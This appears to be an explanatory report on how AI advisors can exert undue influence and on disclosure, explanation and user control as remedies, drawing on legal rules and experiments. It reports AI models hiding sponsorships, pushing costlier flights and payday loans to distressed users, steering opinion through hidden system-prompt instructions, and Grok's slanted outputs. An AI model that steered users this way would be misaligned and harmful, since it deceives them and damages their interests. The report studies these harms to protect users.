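# Disclosure, explanation and user control as safeguards against undue influence by AI advisors

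## What is undue influence by an AI advisor, and what remedies have been proposed?

An AI advisor is an AI system that recommends what a person should believe, choose or do, and leaves the decision to that person. A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT acts as one when a user asks it which flight to book, how to vote on a ballot measure or what to do about an overdue bill. A bank's scoring system that turns down a loan application is not an advisor, because it makes the decision itself.

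An AI advisor usually involves two kinds of company. The provider trains the model or offers it to the public. The operator builds a service on the provider's model, such as a travel site or a budgeting app, and gives the model its instructions. Most of these instructions are in a system prompt, a standing text that the model receives before the conversation starts and that the user usually never sees. One company can be both provider and operator, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

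Either company may have a reason, such as advertising, to prefer one answer over another. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google put ads into the desktop version of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, in May 2025, and that OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026.

### Persuasion, manipulation and undue influence

An advisor can change someone's mind without wronging them. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) divide persuasion into two forms. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. Rational persuasion can still lead to harm, as when someone follows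 good nutritional advice and feeds a child a meal to which the child is allergic. Manipulation does a further kind of harm, which they call process harm, because it damages the person's autonomy whatever the result. They concede that the two forms are hard to separate in practice, since a fitness coach may cite solid evidence about exercise and shame the client's body in the same session.

In *Invisible Influence*, a 2019 conference paper, Susser distinguishes manipulation from honest argument by defining it as imposing a hidden influence on someone's decision-making. Susser starts from the fact that people make most decisions quickly and rely on context, such as which options they see and how those options are described. Software can now arrange that context differently for each person, using data about their preferences and weak points. People who are used to a tool also stop noticing it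 and attend only to the task, so its influence goes unseen even when nobody has tried to hide it. One of Susser's examples is a fitness app that responded to a day of few steps with a list of healthy habits, which included a disguised advertisement for a $40 sleep program. People steered in this way act for reasons they do not understand and so cannot endorse. They often end up worse off as well, because they cannot defend their interests.

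Manipulation may not need to be hidden, since a guilt trip can be obvious and still work. El-Sayed and colleagues note that the philosopher Michael Klenk has also offered counterexamples. Whether manipulation requires intent is disputed too. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue that an AI system may learn to manipulate people even if its designers never meant it to, so a definition that requires human intent would miss some cases.

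Contract law already has a concept of undue influence. Courts in England and the United States can set aside a contract or gift that one party obtained by abusing the other's trust or dependence. The weaker party does not have to prove a lie or a threat. In English law, if a person trusted someone to look after their affairs and then entered a transaction with them that calls for explanation, a court may infer that the stronger party abused the trust. The stronger party then has to rebut the inference, often by showing that the weaker party had independent advice.

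Undue influence needs a broader definition for AI advisors, because their advice also shapes votes and beliefs. Here it means influence that bypasses a person's own judgment by hiding its purpose or by exploiting trust or weakness. The idea of a hidden purpose comes from Susser's account, and the idea of abused trust comes from the law. An advisor can exert undue influence while saying only true things, and without anyone having planned it.

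### Where a slant can enter

A slant can get into the advice at several points between the making of the model and the answer on the screen.

Undue influence can first arise in training. A language model starts by learning to imitate a large body of human text, which includes plenty of sales talk and manipulation. Developers then tune the model on feedback: people score its answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Carroll and colleagues say that an incentive for a behaviour exists when that behaviour raises the reward the system receives in training. If confident or flattering answers score higher than careful ones, training will favour them. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that the raters are a weak check, because manipulation that works on users may also work on them and earn a high score.

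The provider also sets rules about what the model may say and which positions it will defend, which it can apply through further training or a system prompt of its own. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, warn that the companies controlling the most persuasive models could tilt public contests by deciding what those models will and will not argue for, even if everyone had equal access to them. In a crude case of slanted output in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite the episode to illustrate the fear that companies could steer what millions of users believe.

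The easiest way for an operator to slant an AI advisor's recommendations is through the system prompt, since this takes one sentence and no retraining. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt encouraged them to favour certain sponsoring airlines but did not order them to. In more than half of their trials, 18 of the 23 models recommended a sponsored flight that cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. In another test, the user had already chosen a different airline. When models brought up the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average.

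Paid placement is the sale of a position in an AI advisor's answer. The placement can be set in the system prompt, as on the flight site, or an advertising system can choose a sponsor for each question. It appears to influence shoppers. In an experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book after talking to a chatbot that promoted it, compared with 22.4% with ordinary search placement.

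The last point of entry is outside both companies, in the web pages that many chatbots retrieve and build their answers from. A lender or a political campaign can write pages in the hope that chatbots will use them, a practice marketers call generative engine optimization. Velez and colleagues mention it as a growing worry in politics, and think that slanted sources could move people more than the hidden instruction they tested.

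The source of a slant matters for any remedy, because a slant that arose in training has no sponsor to name, and one from a retrieved page may have a sponsor that neither the provider nor the operator knows about.

### Three remedies and a payday loan

Suppose a woman has fallen behind on two credit cards and asks a budgeting chatbot what to do. The chatbot's operator earns a fee for each customer it sends to payday lenders, which offer small loans due in full on the borrower's next payday, usually at a very high annual interest rate. In the system prompt, the operator has instructed the model to mention these lenders when users describe money trouble. The chatbot replies that a payday loan would bring the cards up to date by tomorrow, which is true, but does not mention that card companies often agree to a reduced payment plan.

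Current models will do roughly this. Maier and colleagues told twelve models to promote sponsors that were payday lenders, then had a user describe financial distress. Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, named the lenders or their loans in 958 of 1,000 trials. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, did so in all 200 of theirs. The count relies on keywords, so it would include a reply that warned against such loans, but a hand check of 30 replies put that error below 2%. GPT-4o's promotion of loans that could hurt the user is more troubling because the model mostly left out advertising that was merely unnecessary. When the sponsors were homework services and the user asked for help with a maths problem, it promoted them in only 4 of 100 trials.

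Disclosure would give the woman facts about the advisor. Identity disclosure, which tells people that they are dealing with an AI, adds nothing in her case because she knew that when she opened the app. She would learn from funding disclosure that lenders pay the operator when she applies, and from purpose disclosure that the operator has instructed the chatbot to steer people with money trouble towards its partners. None of these disclosures changes the recommendation, so she has to work out how far to discount it.

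A right to explanation would let her demand the reasons behind the recommendation, but its value depends on which reasons she gets. The chatbot could say that payday loans are fast and don't require a strong credit record. That answer would be accurate, but it would promote the loan again and have little to do with why the loan came first. A faithful explanation names what actually produced the output, which here includes the operator's instruction.

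User calibration would let her set the values the advisor uses to weigh her options. She might rank lowest total cost over the next year above speed, and rule out new borrowing. If the advisor applied those settings, the payday loan would drop to the bottom of the list and the payment plan would move up. Of the three remedies, only this one directly changes the advice. It works only if her settings take priority over the operator's instruction and she knows enough about debt to choose useful ones.

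Disclosure, explanation and user control all rely partly on the user to protect herself, and she may be in no state to do so. Maier and colleagues similarly argue that consumer education and price-comparison sites don't help much when the user is in distress and the loss happens at the moment of the recommendation. They conclude that the model's safety training is the only remaining control.

The remedies were proposed separately. In 2019, Susser came close to proposing purpose disclosure, asking firms to fully disclose the outcomes they intend and the mechanisms they use to achieve them. Susser doubted that openness would be enough and also wanted a strict duty of care that would require systems to advance users' interests "beyond any doubt".

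In *Artificial Influence*, written when chatbot advertising was still hypothetical, Burtell and Woodside (2023) imagined a lonely user asking a virtual partner what to have for dinner and hearing the name of a restaurant that pays for "airtime". They considered four responses and judged none of them airtight: prohibition, clear identification of AI agents, technical work on truthful AI, and legal remedies such as liability. Almost anything can persuade, so a ban would either cover a large share of all AI or leave wide loopholes. People who know they are talking to a machine could still be persuaded by it. Existing advertising law also fits badly. American regulators let sellers boast that a product is the best ever, presumably because buyers discount boasts from an advertiser, but people may believe the same words from an assistant they trust. Of the safeguards this report covers, Burtell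 and Woodside considered only disclosure that an agent is an AI.

A year later, El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, concentrated on what developers can do, such as testing models for manipulation before release and training classifiers to detect it. They devote only one sentence to user control, proposing that users be able to say how much influence they are willing to accept. This is similar to, but narrower than, letting users set the values behind the advice. The demand for reasons developed separately, in European data-protection law.

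### How strong is the influence?

Remedies are worthwhile only if AI advisors can influence people, and in the right conditions they plainly can. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems and human persuaders tried to change people's minds by text. On British policy questions, with agreement measured from 0 to 100, elite debaters shifted people's views 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. The debaters included four world champions, and they had chosen the issues and been paid to prepare. AI shifted views 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

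The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People also had almost no sense of when they were hearing falsehoods, as the share of inaccurate claims barely correlated with their feeling that the other party had made things up. This complicates the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation, because a stream of factual claims looks like rational persuasion but may work more like manipulation if the listener cannot tell which claims are true.

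Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Those participants had agreed to sit through a persuasive conversation lasting a median of 14 minutes. To test persuasion in ordinary use, Velez and colleagues built a working chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it. After four weeks of normal service, one group's chatbot received a hidden instruction to spend the next eight weeks arguing against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. When the researchers scored support for a basic income like a vote on a ballot measure, the covert campaign had shifted it by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, while the open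 conversation had shifted it by 21 points.

Part of the reason is that the opportunity rarely arose. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered the subject. Users with more exposure were no more persuaded, perhaps because a passing remark is a weak argument. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the normal one and were less willing to recommend it.

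This is good evidence against the idea that a chatbot could quietly change a population's views during chats about unrelated topics such as recipes. It is much less reassuring for someone who asks for advice. The woman with the credit cards brings up debt herself, so the operator does not have to wait for a chance to raise it. A smaller test by Velez and colleagues is closer to her situation. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had a similar hidden instruction to present social media favourably. Attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight-week campaign, and more than half of that shift remained three weeks later. The danger is greatest when the user has already chosen the topic and wants an answer, as people who consult an AI advisor normally do.

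### How to judge a remedy

Safeguards should aim for appropriate reliance, which means that people accept advice when it is good and reject it when it is not. Making people distrust an advisor is easy, but it can lead them to reject good advice.

Suppose an AI advisor makes 100 recommendations, 80 sound and 20 slanted, to a user who cannot tell them apart and accepts 70% of each kind. These invented figures show what a remedy has to achieve.

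| | Sound advice accepted (of 80) | Slanted advice accepted (of 20) | Bad choices avoided | Good choices lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 56 | 14 | | |
| Acceptance of all advice falls to 50% | 40 | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| Acceptance of slanted advice alone falls to 30% | 56 | 6 | 8 | 0 |

Being suspicious of all advice avoids 4 bad choices but also loses 16 good ones. This is worthwhile only if a bad choice does more than four times as much harm as a good one does good. The threshold is the ratio of sound to slanted advice, so it varies by advisor. If only 5 recommendations in 100 were slanted, a bad choice would have to do more than 19 times as much harm as a good one does good. That might be true of a payday loan, but would not be of a slightly overpriced hotel.

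User calibration works differently because it can change the advice as well as the user's response to it. If the user's settings turned 10 of the 20 slanted recommendations into sound ones, and acceptance stayed at 70%, the user would accept 63 good recommendations and 7 bad ones. Without being any more vigilant, the user would make 7 more good choices than before and 7 fewer bad ones.

An experiment can distinguish these outcomes only if participants see both sound and slanted advice. If all the advice is slanted, a warning that merely makes people suspicious looks like a success, because acceptance falls from 70% to 50% and the experiment can't measure how much sound advice the warning would have led people to reject.

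## What could an AI advisor disclose, and what does the law require?

Disclosure can range from a one-line notice that the advisor is a machine to an account of the values its designers trained into it. The table ranks five disclosures, from least to most, by how much each would help a user anticipate a slant, using the example of the budgeting chatbot that earns fees from payday lenders.

| Disclosure | What the woman with the credit cards would learn | Who holds the fact | Who could check it |
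|---|---|---|---|
| That it is an AI | No human is advising her | Operator and provider | Anyone who can inspect the service; users often cannot tell from the text |
| Who funds it | Lenders pay the operator | Operator | Regulators or auditors who can see contracts and accounts |
| Which recommendations earn a payment | The operator collects a fee if she takes this loan | Operator, sponsor and any advertising system that chose the sponsor | Regulators or auditors who can match payments to replies |
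| What it has instructions to achieve | The operator told it to mention lenders to people with money trouble | Operator, and the provider if it runs the model | Regulators; sometimes researchers who get the model to repeat its prompt |
| What values its designers built in | How it weighs quick relief against long-term cost when it has no instruction | Provider, and only in part | Researchers who test it on many questions |

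Funding disclosure gives her a reason to be cautious, but she still can't tell which recommendations to doubt. If she knows which ones earn a fee, she can discount those and keep trusting the rest, which is closer to appropriate reliance. Purpose disclosure also covers slants that no outsider pays for, such as an instruction to promote the operator's own products. In principle, she would learn the most from disclosure of the designers' values, because they affect every answer, including answers to questions that no operator foresaw.

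The more informative facts are harder to check. To check payments, a regulator can demand the contracts and invoices. A system prompt is harder to verify, because an operator can show it to an inspector and change it an hour later. Nobody has a complete record of a model's values, because training can produce preferences that no designer chose.

Asking the chatbot whether a reply is sponsored is a poor check. The chatbot has no information about a fee unless someone included it in the prompt or the training data, and in the flight-booking tests by Wu and colleagues, models usually left out the sponsorship even when they had that information. A label that the operator's software adds to a reply is likely to be more reliable than a disclosure the model is supposed to write.

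### The EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires only identity disclosure for advisors. According to the European Commission's *Article 50* page, providers of AI systems meant for direct contact with people must design them so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Providers include businesses that build a chatbot on someone else's model and offer it under their own name, so the operator of the budgeting app would have to comply. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

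The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that the exception for obvious cases should apply only where there is almost no doubt that the user is dealing with an AI, as with a coding tool sold only to professional developers. A company cannot rely on the exception for a service open to the general public if children, elderly people or others less familiar with AI may use it. It also cannot bury the notice in its terms and conditions or merely call the chatbot an "assistant". One prominent notice before the first exchange will usually be enough, but the Commission expects repeated reminders where people run a higher risk of being misled, such as when they receive financial, legal or health advice. The woman with the credit cards could therefore be reminded several times that the chatbot is an AI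 without being told anything about the lenders.

The guidelines say that AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or signing contracts, should also disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting". This resembles funding disclosure but mainly protects the people the agent contacts, rather than its user. A hotel clerk who gets a message from an agent would learn which guest it is acting for. It is much less clear that the guest would learn about a commission that the hotel pays the agent's operator.

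The legal basis for this duty is also uncertain, because Article 50 does not mention it. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* notes a related mismatch, which is that the Commission covers agents merely capable of dealing with people, while the Act covers systems intended to do so. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Article 50 also requires companies to mark AI-generated content and to label some AI-written texts on matters of public interest. Those duties concern where a text came from, and the labelling duty applies to published texts, so neither would reveal a sponsor in a private conversation. The Act's ban on certain manipulative techniques (Article 5) and its right to an explanation of some decisions (Article 86) don't require anyone to name a sponsor either.

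Europeans have to rely mostly on consumer law for funding disclosure. The European Commission points out that Article 50 leaves in place the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which prohibits misleading omissions. The directive requires traders to make a commercial purpose apparent and to disclose payments for a higher position in search results. The budgeting app's operator seems to have to disclose its fee. Whether a chatbot's reply counts as a search result is less certain. The directive also covers only dealings between traders and consumers, so it doesn't apply to political advice.

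### Political advertising in the EU

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) requires far more detail about money than the AI Act does. It has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission. Each political advertisement must have a label that names the sponsor, whoever ultimately controls the sponsor, and the election or legislative process concerned, and that states whether the advertisement was targeted. A longer notice must give the sums paid and state whether the money was public or private and whether it came from outside the EU. If the advertiser used personal data to choose the audience, people are also entitled to information about the logic and main criteria of the targeting. Online advertisements and their notices stay in public archives for seven years so that journalists and rival campaigns can check them.

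The definition covers messages spread "by any means", so it appears to include a chatbot whose operator takes a party's money to recommend its candidate. But these disclosure duties apply only to advertising services that companies normally provide for money or benefits in kind. Under the EU regulation, an organisation that promotes a political message on its own behalf has to follow only the rules on targeting. A provider that trained its model to favour one side of a referendum because its owner preferred that side would therefore apparently need no sponsor label.

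Rules written for advertisements also fit conversation badly. A poster or video stays the same and can be archived, but a chatbot writes a new message for each user, so it is unclear what its operator would have to file. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the EU in 2025, citing the regulation's practical demands and legal uncertainty. Their withdrawal reduced paid influence on those platforms but did not affect slants that nobody pays for.

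### Endorsement rules and chatbot laws in the United States

The main American rule on hidden payments predates AI chatbots. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Its Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023, explain how the ban applies to paid recommendations. An endorser must clearly disclose a connection with the seller if the audience wouldn't expect it and it could affect how much weight they give the endorsement. A fee for each new customer is such a connection. The endorser doesn't have to give every detail, only enough for people to judge how much the connection matters.

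The 2023 revision of the FTC's Endorsement Guides extended the definition of an endorser to anything that appears to be a person, group or institution. It is still debatable whether a chatbot speaking as the operator's own product is an endorser. The FTC could probably find a chatbot's undisclosed advertising deceptive either way, because it also treats an advertisement as deceptive if people cannot recognise it as one. Michael Atleson, then a lawyer at the agency, wrote on its blog in 2023 that people should know when an AI product steers them somewhere because of a commercial relationship.

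These rules cover the most useful fact about the payday loan, which is that the operator earns a fee for this particular recommendation. They do not cover political persuasion, slant without a commercial motive, or the wording of the operator's instructions. The guides are the FTC's interpretation of the law, not law, so the agency has to prove deception in each case.

State chatbot laws mostly require disclosure that the chatbot is an AI. Since 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity to sell them something or influence their vote. The newer laws concern "companion" chatbots, which keep up a continuing, humanlike relationship with a user. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all twelve such laws require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI. The laws in New York,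 California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The four common requirements the paper identifies do not include disclosure of sponsors or instructions.

Most of these laws probably wouldn't cover a budgeting chatbot. Most apply only to bots with humanlike features that sustain a relationship over several conversations, and every law except Hawaii's exempts chatbots with business purposes or other narrow functions. Several also forbid companies to let a chatbot present itself as a mental health professional, which is another way of gaining unearned trust. Tobey and colleagues note that Colorado extends this ban to other licensed professions, including dietitians and attorneys.

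Utah comes closer to requiring disclosure of funding. Under its 2025 law on mental health chatbots, a company whose chatbot advertises a specific product in conversation must identify the advertisement and disclose any sponsorship or business affiliation behind it. A legislature could write the same rule for financial or legal advice, but so far there is little sign that legislatures generally are moving toward such rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. It has columns for regular disclosures and for restrictions on advertising, but none for disclosing sponsors or instructions.

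### What companies publish voluntarily

None of these laws requires a company to publish what it tells its model to do, but some companies publish part of it. Since 2024, OpenAI has released versions of its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, it reorganised the document around five values, which it set out in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Models should be faithful to what people intend, minimise harm, be honest and transparent, support human agency and show care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care as including attention to the circumstances of those affected. A "chain of command" determines which instructions prevail when those of OpenAI, the operator and the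 user conflict.

Two narrower commitments matter more for undue influence. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a promise never to use system messages to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, and a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. A leaked prompt or internal memo could prove that OpenAI had broken either commitment, which makes them more informative than a general value such as care. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compared the October version with its predecessor and found no change to the "red-line principles", which include the promise about system messages.

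That promise does not bind operators. They can steer the model's tone and point of view within safety limits, and OpenAI treats truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that an explicit instruction can override. The company also concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, which usually describes behaviour OpenAI hopes to achieve within about three months. The document leaves out some internal policy distinctions and covers only the model, not other parts of the product such as memory and monitoring. OpenAI has released test scenarios based on the Spec to make the gap between the document and the models' behaviour easier to see.

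Anthropic's equivalent for its Claude models is a constitution, published in a new and much longer form in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's rules of action. The constitution allows operators to restrict and customise Claude and to have it withhold certain facts, but not to direct it to deceive users in ways that damage their interests. Claude should also never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its own Claude apps too. Someone using a budgeting app built on Claude could look up the limits that the operator is supposed to respect in its instructions, but could not read the instructions.

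xAI began publishing prompts under pressure. After Grok's "white genocide" replies in May 2025, the company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's system prompt and started posting Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Two months later, outsiders could read a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. They could also see xAI remove it after the chatbot had posted antisemitic messages.

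In another episode that month, users noticed that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering questions on contested subjects. The programmer Simon Willison examined its prompt and found no instruction to do this. xAI said that the model, when asked for its opinion, looked for what the company or Musk had said in order to align itself with them. Reading the prompt would not have revealed this slant, which users found by watching what the model searched for.

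The largest remaining gap in disclosure is operators' private instructions. Many businesses build services on these companies' models, and most keep their system prompts confidential. They have some reason to, because a prompt can contain work that competitors would copy or security measures that attackers would study. But purpose disclosure doesn't require the full text. The budgeting app's operator could state the purpose of its instruction about lenders and keep the wording private. But without access to the prompt, nobody outside the operator could confirm that the statement was complete.

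### Should designers disclose their moral views?

A slant can also come from the designers' own idea of right and wrong, which disclosing a sponsor or an instruction would not reveal. Wester, Lee and van Berkel (2023) argue in *Moral Transparency as a Mitigator of Moral Bias in Conversational User Interfaces* that designers put such ideas into chatbots, intentionally or not, and should make them explicit. They take the term "moral transparency" from Hayes and colleagues, who use it for the demand that people recognise algorithms as morally biased and examine the values behind them.

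As a deliberately trivial example, Wester and colleagues asked ChatGPT in March 2023 why Eindhoven is better than Amsterdam. It replied that, as an AI language model, it could not call one place objectively better. This wording makes a designer's decision to avoid taking sides sound like a technical limit. The researchers would prefer chatbots to give the actual reason when they refuse or contradict a user. They also suggest offering a choice of responses, much as Microsoft's Bing then let users pick one of three conversational styles, since this would push designers to spell out the alternatives.

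The case for moral transparency is strongest when facts cannot settle the question. Someone deciding whether to move a parent into a care home may get different advice from a model that puts family duty first than from one that puts personal freedom first. If users knew which value the model put first, they could seek a second opinion from someone with different priorities. Perceived character may also affect how far people trust an advisor. In an experiment that Wester and colleagues cite, participants took more risks with partners whom the researchers had described as morally good. The experiment did not test moral transparency.

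Openness about values does not prevent manipulation, though. Wester and colleagues also want chatbots to reduce users' moral biases, and one of their sample replies makes the designer's view clear while using guilt to persuade. The chatbot tells a climate sceptic, "That's not true, and you know it", then asks whether the person cares about the next generation.

Another objection is that a list of values does not predict particular advice. Mowshowitz writes that few people would disagree with OpenAI's five values and that the values often conflict. He also complains that in many of the Spec's new examples, several principles support the same answer, so the examples give little guidance on difficult cases.

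Suppose the woman with the credit cards says she has compared her options and wants a payday loan today. Faithfulness to her intent and respect for her agency favour helping her apply, while harm minimization and care favour raising the payment plan first. One company's advisor could start with the loan and another's with the plan, and both companies could sincerely claim to follow all five values.

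OpenAI partly anticipates this objection. It compares the Spec to a written constitution, which needs rulings on particular cases to show how its principles apply, and argues that a public standard lets people tell whether a behaviour is a mistake or intended. The need for rulings suggests a better kind of disclosure, in which companies publish what their models actually recommend when values conflict. In the payday loan example, a company could report how often its model mentions a payment plan to people in arrears, and whether that changes when an operator's prompt names a lender. Outside researchers could repeat the test without agreeing on what care means.

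## Does it help to tell people who pays for the advice?

In several experiments with human advisors, funding disclosure left the people being advised worse off, even though it should let them discount advice from someone who profits from it. Researchers ran these experiments long before chatbots carried advertising.

### Human advisors and the coin jars

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had one person advise another on the value of a jar of coins. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. The participants were 147 students, some of them advisors and the rest estimators. For each of six jars, an advisor who knew the coins were worth between $10 and $30 examined them closely and wrote down a suggested value. An estimator read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from a metre away, and guessed its value. Estimators earned up to $5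 for an accurate guess.

Some advisors also earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others had a conflict of interest, because they earned more when the estimator guessed too high. One group of estimators did not know their advisors had this conflict. Another group saw a note in bold type, below the advisor's suggestion, saying that the advisor's pay depended on how high the estimate was.

| Average per jar | Advisor gains from accuracy | Advisor gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Advisor gains from high guesses, disclosed |
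|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus advisor's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Conflicted advisors exaggerated more than twice as much with disclosure as without it. Estimators moved about $2.50 further from the advice, but the suggestions rose by $4. The estimators made larger errors and earned less, although the fall in earnings just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

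Most students, however, undervalued the coins in the jars, which were worth $18.16 on average, so inflated advice sometimes pushed them towards the truth. The average guess in the disclosure group was almost exactly right, although individual guesses were further off because they were more scattered. Cain therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the prices of houses in Pittsburgh that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Each estimator kept the same advisor for four rounds, and advisors wrote out the disclosure by hand. Conflicted advisors suggested $236,137 on average without disclosure and $255,394 with it. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly, but they still earned less when they knew about the conflict (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011, *The Limits of Transparency*).

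One explanation for why disclosure makes advice worse is strategic exaggeration, in which advisors expect listeners to discount their advice and inflate it to compensate. The evidence for this is mixed, since a smaller group of advisors toned their advice down to stay believable. Another explanation is moral licensing, in which advisors feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. In a follow-up, participants judged deliberately misleading advice less unethical if a disclosure came first.

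People's estimates shift towards a number they have just heard, even when they have reason to ignore it. This effect is known as anchoring. Cain describes a test in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a figure 50% too high or too low. Some read that the figure came from a person who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. Others read a vague warning modelled on the small print of financial firms. None of the warnings had a significant effect on their answers.

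Anchoring should carry over to AI advisors, because it depends on the listener. Moral licensing depends on guilt, so it is more likely to affect the people behind a chatbot than the chatbot itself. An operator that has added a "sponsored" label may feel less guilty about telling its model to promote products more aggressively.

### The pressure to say yes

Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports six experiments in which people trusted advice less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow it. In one, described by Loewenstein and colleagues, people chose between two die rolls for prizes. One roll was worth more than twice as much on average, but some advisors could win a prize only if the chooser took the worse one. Among people whose advisor recommended the worse roll, 52% took it when the advisor did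 not disclose this conflict of interest and 81% when the advisor did.

The researchers give two reasons why disclosure pressured choosers to follow the advice. Turning down the advice after a disclosure can look like accusing the advisor of corruption. The disclosure also works like a request for a favour, since choosers now know that the advisor will lose a prize if they refuse. The pressure eased when choosers decided in private, had time to think, or learned of the conflict secretly from someone else.

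A person using a budgeting chatbot usually decides in private and has no human advisor to offend, so this pressure is probably weaker. It might be stronger with a companion chatbot that the user regards as a friend, particularly if the disclosure sounds like a plea to keep the service free.

### When disclosure does help

In one experiment, people gave conflicted advice less weight when they also heard from a second, unconflicted advisor. Loewenstein and colleagues found that this seemed to work only if both pieces of advice arrived together, the conflicted advice was clearly biased, and people knew which advisor had the conflict. Someone comparing two chatbots would rarely know that either was free of sponsors. Other research they cite suggests that disclosure works better when people can punish biased advisors or learn from many rounds of feedback, but someone choosing a payday loan can't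 repeat the decision many times to learn how far to trust the advice.

*Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosing a conflict of interest reduced bias where advisors thought clients should come first and increased it where they thought self-interest was normal. A later review, *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023), recommends that disclosures come from an outside party and leave people time to deliberate.

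Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in lab experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the advisor is lying on purpose. Real conflicts of interest more often produce advice that is slanted but sincere, and sponsored advice from a chatbot is closer to that than to an obvious lie.

Deck and Tracy argue in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisors compete for clients. They repeated the coin-jar task with advisors who had reputations to protect. But competition can protect clients only if they find out that they received bad advice. Players in the coin-jar task could learn what a jar was worth, but a traveller may never learn that a cheaper flight was available.

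Disclosure can even weaken the incentive to protect a reputation. *Anonymous Accountability* (Lukyanov and Salakhov, 2026) presents a theoretical model of expert panels in which each expert has a leaning and the public later learns who was right. If the public knows an expert's leaning, it partly excuses a wrong report as the predictable result of that leaning. In a large panel where nearly everyone follows their leaning, experts gain four times as much reputation from following contrary evidence when leanings are secret as when each expert's leaning is named. They gain five times as much when only the number of experts leaning each way is published. For any given set of reports, the public learns as much about the truth from that count as from the names. The count has no such advantage for a single advisor, but the excuse could still apply, so a provider known to favour its sponsors might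 lose little reputation by doing so again.

### How ads entered chatbots

Advertising in chatbots has grown quickly. Maier and colleagues report that Google had extended ads in AI Overviews to eleven more countries by December 2025. OpenAI's test of ads in ChatGPT reportedly reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within six weeks. Salvi and colleagues note that companies had earlier called chat advertising "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort".

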